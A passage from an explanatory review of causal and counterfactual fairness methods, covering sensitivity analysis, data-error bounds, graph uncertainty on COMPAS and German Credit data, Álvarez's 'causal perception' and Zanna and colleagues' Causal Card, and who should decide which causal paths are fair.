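The method reduced accuracy modestly. But Chikahara had to adopt a single diagram for each dataset from earlier research to calculate unfairness on real data, so these results depend on the kind of knowledge the method is designed not to need. The method also assumes that the records include all common causes.

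Neither approach deals well with disputes about which paths are permissible. Chikahara asks the user to name the features that may fairly influence a decision. Russell and colleagues suggest entering the rival moral views as separate models. For example, someone who believes in strict meritocracy might insist that a student's hours of study stay fixed when the analyst changes the student's race in the model.

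Suppose the firm tried this on the housing researcher's diagram. A person who permits the path through district requires r = 0, and a person who forbids it requires r = 0.4 × d. These are the same two equations as before, so everyone would again get the same score. That score meets both requirements, but someone who permits the path probably does so because they want the firm to reward good schooling, and the firm would no longer reward it.

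### Reporting how far a finding moves

An analyst can instead keep one diagram and ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Leavitt and colleagues did this for police stops in New York, calculating how uneven officers' encounters would have to be to explain the racial gap in the use of force.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to predictors. Its main example is a version of the law school predictor that uses personal remainders, the parts of students' earlier grades and exam scores that the model does not explain. In this version, the model includes an arrow from grades to exam scores, and the predictions are fair if the model is right.

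But grades and exam scores may share a hidden cause, in which case the remainders may still depend on race. To test this, Kilbertus and colleagues fit a second model with the same arrows and a chosen correlation, p, between the unexplained parts of the two variables. They use it to generate each student's record as a member of the other race, and feed that record to the original predictor:

Unfairness = average of (prediction from actual record − prediction from counterfactual record)²

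Repeating this for larger values of p shows how quickly fairness deteriorates. The data can't determine p, so someone who knows the field has to judge which values are plausible. With more than two variables, the researchers search for the pattern of correlations, within a given limit, that reduces fairness the most. They tried this on a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from race and three measures of satisfaction.

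In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not those used race as an input. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not like for like, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as the distance from the fair predictor's output, not as the change in output when a person's race changed.

The method also can't help the housing researcher and the sociologist, because it varies hidden correlations while keeping every arrow fixed. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2024) presents a neural-network framework for analysing sensitivity to hidden causes.

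Errors in the data can matter as much as errors in the diagram. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds: records that measure the wrong outcome, records that leave people out, and outcomes affected by the institution's own policies. For example, a bank that charges a high interest rate makes the borrower more likely to default. All 14 standard fairness datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

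Their software calculates the highest and lowest values a fairness measure could have for a given amount of error. They applied it to a predictor trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, which compares people with the same actual outcome. When they allowed for up to 5% of outcomes being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing, the upper limit on unfairness was the largest value possible.

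A small error can have such a large effect because it may fall entirely on one small group. In a dataset of 1,000 people, 5% is 50 people, so if only 40 members of a minority earn a high income, the errors could affect all of them. Demographic parity held up better than the other measures because it compares predictions without using the recorded outcomes.

These limits describe the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Analysts can narrow them by adding assumptions, such as that every recorded reoffence really happened. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption creates a false sense of security, and recommend first running the analysis with few assumptions.

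In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) vary the diagram's arrows. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every diagram equivalent to the ones it finds. They then use each diagram to calculate how many of a classifier's predictions would switch if people's race or sex were different.

On the COMPAS data, this gave 1,061 diagrams without any outside knowledge. The researchers then required race, age and sex to come before criminal history and forbade arrows among those three, which left 352. On these diagrams, when the researchers changed race from white to black, one classifier's prediction switched to reoffending for 26.5% of the people it had predicted would not reoffend (95% interval 24.5% to 29.1%).

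The narrow interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after these restrictions. It leaves out diagrams that link race and age, although reversing an arrow between them was enough to change the sign of Binkytė and colleagues' result on the same dataset. On the Adult data, Valério and colleagues found no discrimination, with high uncertainty, when they imposed no order on the variables. Once they imposed an order, they found with high confidence that women were treated unfairly. That order is easy to defend, since income can't cause a person's sex, but a disputed restriction would have just as much influence. The method also assumes no hidden variables.

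If the dispute is about which causal paths are fair, sensitivity analysis can help once people have stated their positions. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a version for analysts who have already marked some paths as fair. An analyst could run it with each side's markings to see whose conclusion is more vulnerable to hidden causes. But a conclusion that survives every test could still depend on a wrong judgment about which paths are fair.

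### Measuring the disagreement

All these methods treat disagreement about the diagram as a problem to overcome. José Álvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri took a different view in 2025. They call it "causal perception" when people with different causal models draw different conclusions from the same information. People may disagree about which arrows exist, or only about how strong the effects are.

In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) applied the idea to the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, using two simulated credit officers. In the first officer's diagram, gender and age affect applicants' finances, the loan they request and their credit risk. The second officer's diagram is the same except that it omits the direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Álvarez fitted a model based on each diagram to 700 applicants. Each officer then assessed the other 300 and approved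 anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Gap | 59.4 points | 17.0 points |
| AUC | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers made different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants (21.7%). Their accuracy was almost the same, but both were only slightly better than guessing, so this is a disagreement between two weak models. The cutoff also magnifies the difference. When Álvarez set everyone's gender to the same value in both models, the predicted probabilities differed by only about 4 percentage points on average, but many were close to the 70% cutoff, so a small shift changed many decisions.

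Whether the officers count as disagreeing depends on how an analyst measures disagreement. Álvarez compared their predictions using three standard measures of the distance between distributions, with 0.1 as the threshold for disagreement. The Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the probabilities would have to move to match, was 0.039. Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, was 0.428, and Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.591. Álvarez advises auditors to report all three and to try a range of thresholds.

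This case is easier in one respect than the dispute about religion and district, because deleting an arrow usually has consequences that data can test, whereas reversing one can leave an equivalent diagram. If the second officer is right, men and women with the same age, finances and loan terms should be equally good risks. Álvarez's estimate of the direct effect of gender is about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence for keeping the arrow, and a cause missing from the records could produce the same association. The "gender" column is also unreliable, since it comes from a variable that mixes sex with marital status.

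Álvarez prefers not to speak of a true model for human systems, and regards each officer's model as a worldview. That seems too generous for this example. One officer may be wrong about whether gender directly affects credit risk, and leaving the disagreement unresolved would mean ignoring evidence that could correct the mistake.

The approach makes more sense for moral disputes. If two officers accept the same diagram but disagree about whether the bank may use a direct effect of gender, the number of changed decisions shows how much their disagreement affects lending. Álvarez says that preferring one officer's model on such grounds is a normative judgement, which cannot be derived from the measurements. The bank still needs a procedure for the 65 applicants, because it must decide whether to lend to each of them. Álvarez leaves ways of reconciling the officers to future research.

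### Limiting what an institution may claim

Zanna and colleagues shift attention from the model to the claims people make with it. Their principle of "causal humility" has four requirements:

- Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
- Other people can challenge the conclusion when a defensible alternative would lead to a different one.
- "Unresolved" is an acceptable finding, provided the analyst explains what is unresolved and what evidence might help.
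- The strength of a claim, and the action an institution takes on it, stay in proportion to the evidence.

To put this into practice, they propose a Causal Card, a short document that accompanies the analysis when it goes to managers, auditors or regulators. It has six parts, which the firm might fill in like this:

| Part of the card | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Hiring. Claim: belonging to the minority lowers an applicant's chance of a job by 22 points |
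| Causal representation | Two diagrams drawn by experts, with district as a mediator or a confounder |
| Assumptions and omissions | No hidden common causes; no records of landlords' decisions or school quality |
| Stability | The effect is 22 points on one diagram and 10 on the other |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Stop the interviewers' 10-point penalty now; interview former tenants and landlords about the other 12 points |

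The status applies to a particular claim, not to a whole diagram. The claim that minority applicants face a direct penalty of 10 points would count as stable because both diagrams support it, so the firm can act on it without waiting for the researchers to agree about district. Zanna and colleagues stress that humility does not mean inaction, and that uncertainty about a serious harm may be a reason for extra caution.

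Filling in a card takes time and expertise, since someone has to work through the alternative diagrams first. Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether managers would read the cards or act differently because of them. They also have no general rule for deciding which rival diagrams are plausible enough to include, so a firm could call its finding stable after testing it only under similar diagrams. That would be harder if an outside auditor had the power to add a diagram.

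Cards suit moral disputes better than the other methods do, because they can record a contested judgement about whether a path is acceptable separately from a contested fact. The firm could write that it accepts the path through district because the job needs good schooling, and an applicant could then challenge that reason. Someone still has to decide whether the path is acceptable, because the card only records that decision.

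### Who should decide which paths are fair?

Zanna and colleagues propose that analysts document their causal assumptions, and that lawyers, auditors, specialists and the people affected help judge which paths are permissible. The final decision would remain separate from the technical analysis. This separation is sensible because an education researcher may know how strongly family support affects both grades and exam scores, but that doesn't give them special authority to decide whether a law school should reward either.

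The firm should not make the final decision either, since it benefits from a generous view of what it may consider. Applicants have the most at stake, but their interests differ. Forbidding the path through district would help many minority applicants, but majority applicants from the poorer district might ask why their schooling counts against them when other people's doesn't.

Courts already make some of these decisions, as they did with the diploma rule in Griggs. A similar arrangement could work for software. The firm would give its reasons for using a variable, applicants could contest them, and a court or regulator would decide within limits set by legislation. Where the law leaves the choice to the firm, a named manager should make it and publish the reasons.

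The same should apply to choices that look purely technical. When the firm allowed a predictor's scores to change by 6 points, it decided how much unfairness to tolerate on each diagram. A programmer could make that decision by typing a value for ε, without anyone else knowing there was a choice.
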